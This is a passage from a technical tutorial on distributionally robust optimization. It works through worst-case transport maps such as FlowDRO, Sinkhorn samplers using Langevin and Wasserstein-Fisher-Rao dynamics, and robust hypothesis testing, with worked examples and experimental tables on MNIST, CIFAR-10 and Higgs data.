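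Some radii have no matching $\lambda$. In the device example, the reading $2$ moves to failure once $\lambda$ falls below $1$, and the reading $-1$ follows once $\lambda$ falls below $1/4$. At $1/4$ the mean squared movement jumps from $0.33$ to $1.67$, so no $\lambda$ gives $0.81$, and the rule would keep moving $\lambda$ back and forth across $1/4$. The exact solution moves part of the probability at $-1$ to failure and leaves the rest in place. An implementation with one moved copy per data point, such as that of Sul and colleagues, cannot do this. When $2\lambda>L$, the points move continuously as $\lambda$ changes, so the problem does not arise.

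### Weak penalties and new inputs

When $2\lambda<L$, the penalised objective can have several peaks, and gradient ascent usually finds a nearby one. Consider a single data point at $0$ and the loss $v+2\sin v$, for which $L=2$. At $\lambda=2$ there is one peak, near $0.65$. At $\lambda=0.05$, ascent from $0$ with a step size of $1/2$ moves to $1.5$, then to $2.00$, and settles at $1.98$, where the penalised value is $3.62$. The true maximum is $6.78$, at about $7.96$. A certificate computed from $3.62$ would be too low by more than $3$.

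Sinha and colleagues accept that with weak penalties their method becomes a heuristic like PGD. Stress tests usually look for large shifts, which require weak penalties, so this limits the method most where worst-case samples are most wanted. Starting the search from more points would help, but it can't prove that the global maximum has been found. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) instead treats the worst case as a distribution to sample from, with algorithms meant to cover non-convex losses.

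Even if every search succeeds, each new observation needs a separate search. At 15 steps per search, 10,000 new images require 150,000 gradient evaluations, all of which must be repeated if the classifier changes. Each search also needs the image's label, because the loss depends on it, so someone must first label the new images or guess their labels. A learned transport map replaces the repeated searches with one function that applies to any input.

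## How can a learned map generate worst-case samples for new data?

In the running example, the worst-case map is $T(x)=2x$, so it sends a new observation of $3$ to $6$ without a search. A neural network's loss gives no such formula, but one can train a second network to approximate $T$ and then apply it to inputs it was not trained on. Xu and colleagues do this with FlowDRO, mainly for fixed classifiers.

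### From distributions to maps

To train a map, one needs an objective that contains $T$ in place of $Q$:

$$\max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta,T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

The maximum is over all functions $T$ for which $\|T(x)\|^2$ has a finite average under $P$. Each $T$ produces a pushforward of $P$, which is the distribution of $T(x)$ when $x$ comes from $P$. As Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2026 tutorial, anyone who has $T$ can sample from the pushforward by drawing $x$ from $P$ and applying $T$.

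This objective penalizes the distance that $T$ moves the points, which can exceed the Wasserstein distance. In the running example, a map that sends $-1$ to $4$, $0$ to $0$ and $2$ to $-2$ produces the same distribution as doubling. Its mean squared movement is $13.67$, but the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is still $1.67$.

By Brenier's theorem, if $P$ has a density (and both distributions have finite variance), some map $T_Q$ from $P$ to $Q$ achieves the smaller number:

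$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|T_Q(x)-x\|^2 .$$

The map is unique, except on a set of points with probability zero. It is the gradient of a convex function, which on a line means it keeps points in order. For example, the map that doubles each point is the derivative of the convex function $x^2$.

Xu and colleagues use the theorem to prove that searching over maps is equivalent to searching over distributions. For any map $T$, let $Q$ be the pushforward of $P$ under $T$. Moving points by $T$ is one way to turn $P$ into $Q$, so the average squared movement is at least $W_2(P,Q)^2$, and the map's objective value is no higher than that of $Q$ in the original problem. Conversely, for any $Q$, the average squared movement under the map $T_Q$ is exactly $W_2(P,Q)^2$, so the two objective values are equal. The two problems therefore have the same maximum, and the best map produces a worst-case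 distribution. Training uses the average squared movement, so it never has to compute a Wasserstein distance. The proof also works if some other finite score of the distribution, such as its variance, replaces the average loss.

The density matters because a map sends each point to only one place. If all of $P$ sits at $0$, no function can send half of the probability to $-1$ and half to $1$. If $P$ is instead uniform between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, a function can do this by sending the negative values to $-1$ and the positive ones to $1$.

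For the penalised problem with an average loss, the requirement is stronger than necessary, because choosing a best $v$ for each $x$ gives a map even when $P$ is a training set. With a fixed radius, a map may be unable to produce the worst case. In the device example, the worst case moved half of the probability at $-1$ to failure and left the other half in place, which no map on three readings can do.

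For a smooth loss, the backward Euler condition from the previous section also works in reverse:

$$x=T(x)-\gamma\,\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v)\Big|_{v=T(x)} .$$

Recovering a nominal point from its worst-case point therefore takes one gradient evaluation, while going forward takes a search. In the running example, the worst-case point $6$ maps back to $6-\tfrac12\cdot 6=3$. The formula also implies that two different nominal points never map to the same worst-case point, though they can without smoothness. In the device example with $\gamma=2$, every reading between $1$ and $3$ maps to $3$, so a smooth nominal distribution produces a worst-case distribution with positive probability at that single value.

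### What a training set determines

In practice, the average over $P$ becomes an average over training points, which determines $T$ only at those points. The map $2x+x(x+1)(x-2)$ sends the training points $-1$, $0$ and $2$ to $-2$, $0$ and $4$, just as $2x$ does, so it also reaches the maximum of $1.67$. But it sends the new point $3$ to $18$, where the loss is $162$ and the penalty for moving is $225$, giving a penalised value of $-63$. The map $2x$ sends $3$ to $6$, where the penalised value is $9$.

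Getting $6$ therefore depends on restricting the maps. Suppose $T(x)=ax$. The average score is $\tfrac53\big(\tfrac{a^2}{2}-(a-1)^2\big)$, which is highest at $a=2$. Gradient ascent from $a=1$ with a step size of $0.3$ gives $1.5$, $1.75$ and $1.875$, the same progress as the separate searches in the previous section. Here the updates use all three data points to adjust the same $a$, which also applies to $3$.

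A neural network is far more flexible than $ax$. Xu and colleagues argue that networks "implicitly regularize" the solution, so that the worst case is continuous. This argument is more convincing for strong penalties, because the exact map is then also smooth. Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on how fast the exact map can change. When $\gamma<1/L$, the bound implies that the worst-case positions of two points are at most $1/(1-\gamma L)$ times as far apart as the points themselves.

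In the running example, this factor is $2$ at $\gamma=1/2$ and $10$ at $\gamma=0.9$. A new input that lies $0.1$ from a training point therefore ends up within $0.2$ of that point's worst-case position at $\gamma=1/2$, but only within $1$ at $\gamma=0.9$. Larger shifts require more training data to determine the map equally well.

### A map made of motion

FlowDRO represents $T$ as motion over time. A network $f$ with parameters $\varphi$ gives the velocity of a point at each position and time, and the map sends the point to where it is at time $1$:

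$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=f(x(t),t;\varphi),\qquad T(x)=x+\int_0^1 f(x(t),t;\varphi)\,dt,\qquad x(0)=x .$$

This construction is a neural ordinary differential equation. In the running example, the velocity $f(x,t)=x\ln 2$ gives the doubling map. The point $2$ passes through $2.83$ at half time and reaches $4$ at the end. Paths cannot meet if the velocity is smooth enough, so one can also run the map backwards. Stopping early gives milder samples, but the training objective depends only on the end of the path, so these samples need not be the worst cases for a smaller radius.

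To train $\varphi$, we substitute this $T$ into the objective and follow the gradient, which passes through the classifier while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. Flow models that generate images are trained in a similar way, often with the same penalty on squared movement. They move the data towards a Gaussian distribution, whereas FlowDRO moves the data towards high loss, with no target distribution chosen in advance. Unlike a generative adversarial network, FlowDRO doesn't need a second network to evaluate the samples.

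### Training in blocks

Xu and colleagues divide the map into blocks, each with its own small velocity network:

1. Train the first block on the data, with penalty parameter $\gamma_1$.
2. Move all the data through the trained block.
3. Train the next block on the moved data, with its own $\gamma_2$, and continue in the same way.

The full map applies the blocks in order. A small block is easier to train than one large network and takes less memory, which allows larger batches and more accurate integration. The user can also stop adding blocks once the samples degrade the model's performance enough.

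As in the rounds of Volpi and colleagues, each block penalizes movement only from a point's latest position. In the running example, three blocks with $\gamma=1/2$ move the point $2$ to $16$, while a single search moves it to $4$. Three equal blocks together produce the doubling map if each has a $\gamma$ of about $0.21$. Dividing $1/2$ by three gives $0.17$, and three blocks with that value multiply each point by only $1.73$ in total. In general, one has to measure the radius after training.

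With more than one feature, the output of the blocks may also not be the exact worst case for any radius. If the running example has a second feature $w$ with a loss of $w^2/4$, three blocks with $\gamma=1/2$ multiply the first feature by $8$ and the second by $2.37$. A single search that multiplies the first feature by $8$ has $\gamma=7/8$ and multiplies the second by only $1.78$. No single $\gamma$ gives both of the blocks' factors, so the equivalence result applies to each block separately but not to the chain.

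### Cost per sample

FlowDRO computes the integral numerically, using a standard method that evaluates the velocity network four times per time step. With $S$ steps per block, $K$ blocks and $N$ samples, one pass through the data takes $4SKN$ evaluations. Doubling the data therefore doubles the computation per pass, but multiplies the estimated computation for the discrete linear program by sixteen. Training takes many passes, and each pass also needs gradients from the classifier.

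Generating a worst-case sample for a new input can also take substantial computation. The CIFAR-10 map described below has three blocks of three steps, so each new image takes 36 evaluations of a velocity network. The pointwise search of Sinha and colleagues took 15 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. Which is faster depends on the sizes of the two networks. The map's clearer advantage is that, once trained, it can be used without the classifier or its gradients.

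A learned map does not remove the need for labels. Cheng and colleagues let the map depend on the class, so they still need a new image's label before they can move the image. The network that Xu and colleagues describe for CIFAR-10 appears to take only the encoded image, so a single map would have to serve all ten classes.

### From noise to worst-case samples

The map still needs nominal points to start from. To supply as many as a user wants, Xu and colleagues propose a separate flow model, $T_{\text{gen}}$, that turns Gaussian noise into points resembling the data. The two stages together give

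$$v=T\big(T_{\text{gen}}(z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Fitting a normal distribution to the running example's data gives a mean of $0.33$ and a standard deviation of $1.25$. The generator is then $T_{\text{gen}}(z)=0.33+1.25z$, which turns a noise value of $1$ into $1.58$, and the learned map moves that to $3.16$. For labelled data, the generator can start from different noise for each class, so a user can request a worst-case image of an 8.

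Any error in the generator carries over to the worst-case samples, and the second stage can enlarge it. In this example, the second stage doubles the error. The FlowDRO experiments transform existing data and include no results for the full two-stage sampler.

### Tests on fixed classifiers

The experiments date from 2023 and use simulated data and small images. The simplest compares FlowDRO with the discrete program for hypothesis testing, on one-dimensional samples from two normal distributions centred at $0$ and $2$. Each method moves the two distributions towards each other, within a radius of $0.1$, to make them harder to tell apart. Unlike the discrete program, FlowDRO produced smooth distributions and a map that also worked on new test samples.

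This comparison is an illustration, with plots but no error rates. The two radii may not be comparable, because Xu and colleagues state a Wasserstein-2 radius but the discrete program in their appendix limits the unsquared distance.

The next test used handwritten zeros and eights from MNIST and a classifier with 99% test accuracy. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, reduced each image's 784 pixels to 16 numbers. Both methods worked on these numbers, and the classifier labeled the rebuilt images. Xu and colleagues measured the Wasserstein-2 distance between the original and worst-case samples. At the same or a smaller distance, FlowDRO's samples gave a higher loss and lower accuracy than the other method's, with both 200 and 500 training images. The paper presents these results as curves, without exact values.

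We can learn little from this result about how continuous and discrete worst cases compare, because the two methods solved different problems. The discrete program maximises the overlap between the zeros and the eights without using the classifier, while FlowDRO maximises the loss of the same classifier used to evaluate the samples. A fairer comparison would test FlowDRO against the pointwise search on the same codes, since both use the classifier's loss.

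In the largest test, Xu and colleagues attacked VGG-16, an image classifier, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. FlowDRO used three blocks with $\gamma=10$ and worked on images encoded as 192 numbers each. They compared it with two PGD attacks, one limiting the Euclidean size of the change to an image and the other limiting the largest change to any pixel value. They set all three attacks to the same mean squared Euclidean change per test image.

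| Test images | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.03 | 87.02% |
| PGD, Euclidean limit | 6.22 | 61.44% |
| PGD, largest-change limit | 10.51 | 41.57% |
| FlowDRO | 32.32 | 24.22% |

The theorem in the previous section predicts the direction of this result, at least against the Euclidean attack. The size of the gap is less informative, because the Euclidean attack seems to have stopped well short of its optimum. The two PGD attacks differ by 20 percentage points at the same average squared change, even though a perfect Euclidean attack could copy most of the other attack's changes.

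The autoencoder also complicates the comparison, because reconstructing an image can alter it even if FlowDRO does not move its latent code. The comparison includes no accuracy for images that only went through the autoencoder.

The accuracies are also easier to interpret than the losses. The classifier labels 87% of the unchanged images correctly, yet its average loss on them is $2.03$, close to the $2.30$ it would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. It must therefore be extremely confident in some of its mistakes, and a few such mistakes can dominate the average.

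In a further MNIST experiment, FlowDRO tended to move digits that were already near the edge of their class into a neighbouring class, and it mostly changed the strokes and left the background alone. This fits the objective, since a short move across a class boundary can raise the loss a lot. However, some moved digits may really have become another digit, in which case the classifier's prediction is correct even though it is counted as an error.

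Xu and colleagues also applied FlowDRO to privacy, altering images before release so that a classifier could not identify their contents. In one version, each image was the average of nine digits, each from a different class, and the classifier had to predict the missing class. For the same amount of Euclidean change, FlowDRO caused more errors than Gaussian or Laplace noise. Random noise is easy to beat, however, because it is not designed to fool the classifier. They leave open how to give the method a formal privacy guarantee.

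### Between the theorem and the trained network

The equivalence result applies to the best possible map and assumes exact averages over $P$. A trained network can fall short of that map for several reasons, even with a single block.

The network may be unable to represent the worst-case map. In the device example with $\gamma=2$, readings just above $1$ jump to $3$, while readings just below $1$ stay where they are. A continuous map must send some readings to values in between, such as $2$, where they incur the penalty for moving without causing a failure. A more flexible network can narrow the range of readings affected but cannot eliminate it.

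Training can also stop at a poor map. Xu and colleagues prove that, when $\gamma<1/L$, any local solution of the penalised problem over distributions that has a density is the global solution. They report no value of $L$ for their classifiers, so it is unclear whether $\gamma=10$ on CIFAR-10 meets the condition. In the earlier example with the loss $v+2\sin v$, which also had $\gamma=10$, the search from $0$ stopped far short of the true maximum. A map that initially leaves every point in place could stop at the same position.

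A map learned from finite data can also fail on new points, as the cubic map did when it was perfect on three training points but badly wrong at $3$. Cheng and colleagues' theory covers training the map and the classifier together, but they say it leaves out the effect of finite samples. It also leaves out the network's approximation error, because the analysis treats $T$ as an arbitrary function. Neither paper gives a bound on how far a trained network's samples are from the true worst case on new data.

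One can still check a trained map on new data, at the cost of one classifier gradient per point. For $v=T(x)$, compute

$$r(x)=\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{\gamma}(v-x),$$

which is zero if $v$ is the exact worst-case position. When $\gamma<1/L$, an inequality that Cheng and colleagues prove implies that $v$ lies within $\|r(x)\|/(1/\gamma-L)$ of that position. Suppose a poorly trained map in the running example multiplies by $1.5$ and sends $3$ to $4.5$. Then $r=4.5-2\cdot1.5=1.5$ and $1/\gamma-L=1$, so the bound is $1.5$, which is exactly the distance from $4.5$ to $6$. For weaker penalties $r$ can be zero at a local maximum, so a small value no longer proves that the map is right.

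Even an exact map gives only one worst-case sample for each nominal point. If two very different changes to an image would increase the loss equally at the same transport cost, the map always returns the same one.

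## How can random sampling produce a continuous worst case?

A transport map can send the device reading of $0$ to only one of the two failure thresholds, $-3$ and $3$. Sinkhorn DRO instead gives each data point a distribution of worst-case positions. Sampling from that distribution requires a random process rather than a deterministic search.

### A smooth component around each data point

Let $q_x$ be the density of the places to which probability at $x$ moves. Sinkhorn DRO adds one term to the penalised problem:

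$$\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q_x}\Big[\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma}\log q_x(v)\Big].$$

The density is high where probability is concentrated, so the new term penalizes concentration, and the entropy weight $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. A single point with positive probability would have infinite density, so the term rules out discrete distributions, as Zhang and Wang note.

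To solve the problem for one $x$, write $h(v)=\ell(\theta,v)-\|v-x\|^2/(2\gamma)$ for the penalised score and define the density

$$g_x(v)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2\gamma\,h(v)}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $Z_x$ makes it integrate to one. Taking logarithms gives $h(v)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma}\big[\log g_x(v)+\log Z_x\big]$. Substituting this into the objective leaves $\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma}\big[\log Z_x-\mathrm{KL}(q_x,g_x)\big]$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two densities agree, so the best choice is $q_x=g_x$. The worst-case distribution for a training set is therefore the mixture $\frac1n\sum_i g_{x_i}$, the form derived in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

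In the running example, with $\theta=0$ and $\gamma=1/2$, the exponent is

$$\frac{v^2/2-(v-x)^2}{\varepsilon}=-\frac{(v-2x)^2}{2\varepsilon}+\frac{x^2}{\varepsilon},$$

so $g_x$ is a Gaussian centred at $2x$ with variance $\varepsilon$. The worst case puts one third of the probability on each of three Gaussians, centred at $-2$, $0$ and $4$. Its average loss is $3.33+\varepsilon/2$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the Gaussians shrink to the three points of the discrete solution.

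The scale of $\varepsilon$ differs between papers. Some penalize half the squared distance, so their $\varepsilon$ must be doubled to match the one used here.

With a constant loss, each component would be a Gaussian centred at $x$ with variance $\varepsilon/2$. This smoothed copy of the data, rather than the training set, is the centre of a Sinkhorn ambiguity set. If the radius is too small to include it, the set is empty.

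Smoothing the data and then applying a KL penalty gives a different worst case from Sinkhorn DRO. In the running example with $\varepsilon=1$ and a KL penalty of weight $1$, the same three Gaussians appear, but the one at $4$ has 94% of the probability. Sinkhorn DRO keeps one third on each because the total probability from each data point is fixed. It can still divide one point's probability between separate regions. For the device reading of $0$, with $\gamma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 99.9% of the probability lies just beyond the two failure thresholds, half on each side.

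### Adding noise to the search

For a neural network, $Z_x$ has no formula, but sampling from $g_x$ does not require it. Xu and Zhu use Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method that follows a gradient and adds Gaussian noise. Their framework, Gradient Flow Sampler-based DRO, starts several copies of a data point, called particles, at $v=x$ and repeats

$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\Big[\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v)-\frac1\gamma(v-x)\Big]+\sqrt{\frac{\eta\varepsilon}{\gamma}}\;\xi,$$

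with a fresh standard Gaussian $\xi$ at each step. Without the noise this is the search in WRM. With it, the particles keep moving after they reach the peak, and their positions over time follow $g_x$ approximately.

The step size $\eta$ causes part of the error. In the running example with $\eta=1/2$, each step still halves a particle's distance to $2x$, but also adds noise of variance $\varepsilon$. The positions settle around the right centre, but with a variance of $4\varepsilon/3$ instead of $\varepsilon$. At $\eta=0.1$ the variance is only 5% too large, though the particles need more steps to settle.

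When the penalised score has a single peak, sampling does not require a long run. Xu and Zhu's rejection sampler finds the peak, draws from a Gaussian around it, and accepts or rejects each draw so that the accepted ones follow $g_x$. In the running example, the Gaussian is exactly $g_x$, so the sampler accepts every draw. In general, the sampler needs $\gamma<1/L$, and the bound on the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the number of features. At $\gamma L=1/2$, the bound is $3^{d/2}$ for $d$ features, or 243 draws for ten.

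### Particles that die, multiply or repel

Noise can carry a particle out of a local peak, but this may take a long time. Xu and Zhu therefore add a second mechanism, based on a geometry called Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao (WFR). Each particle has a weight $w$, which changes after every move according to

$$w\leftarrow w^{\,1-\varepsilon\eta_w/(2\gamma)}\,\exp\!\big(\eta_w\,h(v)\big),$$

where $\eta_w$ is a separate step size. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to one. When a particle's weight falls below a threshold, the algorithm deletes it and places a new one at the position of another, randomly chosen particle. The two share their combined weight equally.

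In the earlier example with the loss $v+2\sin v$ and $\gamma=10$, the search stopped at a peak with a score of $3.62$ and missed the highest peak, which has a score of $6.78$. Suppose $\varepsilon=20$ and one particle sits at each of these peaks. Their weights tend towards 4% and 96%. If the threshold is 5%, the particle on the lower peak falls below it, dies and reappears on the higher peak.

Copying helps only after some particle has reached the better peak. All particles start at $x$, so noise has to carry the first one across the valley between $x$ and that peak. This is likely at $\varepsilon=20$, but crossings are roughly a hundred million times rarer at $\varepsilon=2$. In theory, the WFR version converges faster than plain Langevin dynamics from a good enough start, but Xu and Zhu say nobody can verify that condition in these problems.

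Their Stein version replaces the noise with repulsion. For $m$ particles and a kernel $k$ that measures how close two particles are, particle $i$ moves by

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[k(v_j,v_i)\,\nabla\log g_x(v_j)+\nabla_{v_j}k(v_j,v_i)\Big].$$

The first term moves the particle uphill along an average of its neighbours' gradients, and the second pushes it away from those neighbours. With one particle, the second term has no effect and the method reduces to gradient ascent. With a few, the first term still dominates. In Xu and Zhu's tests, the particles for one data point ended up close together.

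### Tests of the gradient-flow samplers

Xu and Zhu trained classifiers on the samples and measured their errors under PGD attacks. In the largest experiment, they fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, eight particles per image and 20 steps. One baseline, the Sinkhorn dual method, draws randomly perturbed copies of each image and gives more weight to those with higher loss, but doesn't move any of them toward higher loss. The table gives test errors under attacks of size $0.01$, averaged over five runs.

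| Training method | Error, no attack | Error, Euclidean attack | Error, largest-change attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.35% | 55.38% | 72.46% | 19 |
| WRM | 6.27% | 47.76% | 65.07% | 195 |
| Sinkhorn dual | 14.12% | 25.33% | 30.19% | 85 |
| Langevin | 12.09% | 21.81% | 26.18% | 711 |
| WFR | 11.10% | 20.63% | 25.18% | 1,022 |

Both samplers more than halve WRM's error under attack, but nearly double its error on clean images. Most of the gain comes with the dual method, which never follows the loss gradient in the image, and this suggests that the noise itself causes much of the improvement. Even if the classifier's gradient were zero, the Langevin settings would add random noise with a standard deviation of about $0.16$ to every pixel value. The comparison does not include a model trained on images with plain Gaussian noise of that size, which would separate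 the effect of the noise from that of the gradient.

The birth-and-death step reduces the error less, by about one percentage point, which is roughly one standard deviation across runs. It also makes each epoch take 44% longer.

On MNIST, a smaller network trained with the WFR sampler had the same clean error as ordinary training, 0.92%. Under the strongest Euclidean attack, its error was 20.81%, compared with 21.57% for Langevin, 24.20% for the dual method, 27.44% for ordinary training and 29.22% for WRM. In a separate comparison under one medium-sized attack, the WFR sampler had a lower error than WRM whichever tested values of $\gamma$ the two methods used. Its highest error was 10.92%, and WRM's lowest was 12.94%.

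The other versions did badly when Xu and Zhu compared them on a simpler task, training a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. The Stein version performed almost identically to WRM, and the rejection sampler did no better than ordinary training.

In a small two-dimensional test, the training points lay inside and outside a circle, and Xu and Zhu had removed every point from one quadrant. The WFR samples began to fill the empty quadrant, while the WRM samples did not, and the WFR model's boundary came closer to the true circle. When the uncertain quantity was a single number between $-1$ and $1$, the WFR sampler was only marginally better than WRM, since the worst cases cluster near the limits with either method.

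In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Xu and Zhu say that the method offers many worst-case scenarios instead of one. They illustrate this with photographs of faces, each encoded as 512 numbers, and a linear gender classifier. For the same photograph, the three particles with the highest weights give visibly different faces. But a linear classifier's loss changes along only one direction in this 512-dimensional space. In the other 511 directions, $g_x$ is the original code plus Gaussian noise. The faces therefore differ almost entirely in ways that don't affect the classifier, so they don't show different ways of fooling it. At $\varepsilon=1$, the noise was strong enough to ruin the images.

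### Keeping particles between training steps

Wang independently developed a similar method in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (December 2025). He treats training as a two-level problem in which the upper level chooses $\theta$ and the lower level has one sampling problem for each data point.

His double-loop algorithm runs Langevin dynamics almost to convergence before each update of $\theta$, as Xu and Zhu do. The single-loop algorithm keeps the particles from one update to the next. It picks a batch of data points, moves their particles by one Langevin step, and then updates $\theta$ using a running average of past gradients. Each update takes much less computation, but the particles always lag behind the current model, and the algorithm must store them for the whole training set.

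For the double loop, Wang proves that the number of gradient evaluations needed to bring the gradient of the robust objective down to size $\varrho$ grows as $\varrho^{-6}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving $\varrho$ thus multiplies the bound by about 64. The paper's introduction announces $\varrho^{-4}$ for the single loop, but its theorem proves $\varrho^{-6}$, multiplied by the size of the training set divided by the batch size. The theorem also assumes infinitely many particles per data point. The proven bounds therefore give no reason to prefer the single loop, whatever its practical advantage. (Wang also found a flaw in Xu and Zhu's own convergence proof, which they have since corrected.)

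These guarantees improve on the theory of WRM by replacing its single-peak requirement with a weaker condition, the log-Sobolev inequality. The constant in this inequality controls how fast the sampler converges. For a loss that varies by at most $B$, Wang's lower bound on the constant contains the factor $\exp(-8B\gamma/\varepsilon)$ in the notation used here. This factor shrinks exponentially as the penalty weakens or the noise decreases, for the same reason that particles at $\varepsilon=2$ almost never crossed the valley.

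Wang found that the single loop had lower error rates than Wasserstein DRO under PGD attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the scaling used here, $\varepsilon=0.2$ worked best on MNIST against weak attacks and $\varepsilon=2$ worked best against strong ones. On CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=0.02$ already helped, but at $\varepsilon=2$ the classifier's accuracy on clean images fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

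### Learning the sampler for a hypothesis test

Sinkhorn sets also solve a problem in robust hypothesis testing, where the discrete least favorable distributions gave no decision at new points. *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (Wang and Xie, 2022) obtains least favorable distributions that extend beyond the training samples. *Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) works with the actual error probabilities, using a conic program with some integer variables. Such programs grow quickly with the number of samples.

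Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Generative Neural Networks for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Hypothesis Testing*, train a sampler instead. They use a smooth substitute for the error probabilities, which makes the best test for any two densities $q_0$ and $q_1$ a likelihood ratio test. The least favorable pair then maximises

$$2\int\sqrt{q_0(v)\,q_1(v)}\,dv-\lambda_0 S_\varepsilon(P_0,Q_0)-\lambda_1 S_\varepsilon(P_1,Q_1),$$

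where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the two training sets, $S_\varepsilon$ is the transport cost with its entropy term, and $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are penalties. The integral is $1$ when the densities are equal and $0$ when they do not overlap.

The method has three steps:

1. Replace each training point with a small Gaussian, which gives each class a smooth distribution that is easy to sample.
2. Draw points from it and move them with a map, one for each class.
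3. Estimate the objective from the moved points and adjust both maps to raise it.

Because the smoothed data have a density, Brenier's theorem guarantees that the gradient of some convex function maps them to the worst case. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a neural network that can only represent convex functions and take its gradient as the map. The smoothing also affects the map's shape. In the running example, doubling every smoothed point would give Gaussians with variance $2\varepsilon$, twice the correct value. For small $\varepsilon$, the correct map moves the centres to $-2$, $0$ and $4$ but stretches each cluster by a factor of only about $1.4$.

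After training, generating a new worst-case sample takes one random draw and one gradient of the network. Classifying a new observation takes more work because the test uses both densities at that point. Computing them requires tracing the observation back through each map, which means solving two small optimisation problems.

In the largest test, the classifier had to tell simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson from background events, using 21 measurements.

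| Method | Accuracy, 1,000 samples per class | Accuracy, 10,000 samples per class | Seconds at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Sinkhorn test | 68.1% | 76.7% | 3.0 |
| FlowDRO | 62.1% | 69.9% | 3.5 |
| Support vector machine | 64.1% | 71.6% | 8.7 |
| Small neural network | 57.9% | 64.9% | 21.4 |

The linear program for the Wasserstein test produced no acceptable solution within 30 minutes. These accuracies are averages over majority votes on groups of one to ten observations from the same class, so they are higher than single-observation accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not run the earlier Sinkhorn conic programs in these tests, so the comparison does not measure how much time the learned sampler saves over those programs.

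On MNIST, with 25 training images per class and five digits in each class, the learned test reached 85.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 75.6% for the Wasserstein test and 71.9% for FlowDRO. The results under attack need further checking, because with 2,000 Higgs samples per class, the learned test scored 71.3% without an attack and 72.3% under the strongest one. The two figures come from separate sets of trials, but an attack that does not lower accuracy may have failed to find damaging inputs. Attacks built against another classifier and then applied to this one would help test whether such inputs exist.

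The method is also sensitive to its settings. On simulated data with 100 features and ten training samples per class, its best accuracy was 96%, compared with 81% for the Wasserstein test. But at one penalty setting, accuracy fell from 86% to 50% and then rose to 93% as the entropy weight increased across three neighbouring values. With so few samples, cross-validation may not reliably avoid the bad settings.

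### When several samples are worth the cost

A Langevin run with eight particles and 20 steps takes 160 gradient evaluations per image, eight times as many as a single search of the same length. The extra samples are worth the added computation only if they differ in ways that matter to the user.

Where the penalty is strong enough for a single peak, there is a much cheaper way to get nearly the same samples. For small $\varepsilon$, $g_x$ is close to a Gaussian centred on the ordinary worst-case point $T(x)$, with covariance

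$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(I-\gamma H)^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $T(x)$. In the running example this is exactly $\varepsilon$. One search, or one pass through a learned map, followed by Gaussian noise of the right shape would then replace the whole run.

Sampling is more useful when the score has several peaks, because separate particles can reach different failures. But Langevin runs are also slowest in those cases, and raising $\varepsilon$ to speed them up makes the samples noisier. A learned sampler avoids the repeated runs, although the one by Zhang and colleagues handles only two classes. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) uses the Sinkhorn worst case to deliberately generate outliers, far from the training set, in a space of encoded data.

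## How do generative models serve as the adversary?

The earlier methods start from a distance between distributions, such as Wasserstein or KL, and search for the worst distribution within it. Another approach starts from a generative model, a neural network trained to produce samples that resemble the data. Write $Q_\varphi$ for the distribution that the network produces with parameters $\varphi$. The robust problem becomes

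$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\varphi\in\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q_\varphi}[\ell(\theta,v)],$$

where $\Phi$ contains the parameters that keep $Q_\varphi$ close to the data. The ambiguity set is now whatever the network can produce within that limit. The inner maximisation becomes a matter of training a network, but it can only find distributions that the network can represent.

Two methods from 2021 use a generative model as the adversary and restrict its distribution to a KL or Wasserstein ball. Methods from 2025 and 2026 replace the ball with a limit on the generator's training loss or its parameters.

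### A language model that reweights text

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, wanted text classifiers that also work for groups of people who are rare in the training data, without knowing those groups in advance. Their adversary was a small language model built like GPT-2. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and a label marker at the start of the text let this one assign a probability to the text and label together. They trained it on general text and then on the classification data to get the starting parameters $\varphi_0$.

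Their problem limits $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\varphi,P)$, but there is no practical way to keep a language model inside a KL ball. Gradients estimated from sampled text also vary too much to train on. Michel and colleagues therefore relaxed the problem in two steps:

1. They replaced the limit with a penalty of fixed weight $\lambda$. The ideal adversary is then roughly the exponential weighting from the first section.
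2. They trained the language model to match that weighting. Minimising the KL divergence of $Q_\varphi$ from the target would require sampling text from the model, so they minimised the divergence of the target from $Q_\varphi$ instead.

The adversary's objective is then

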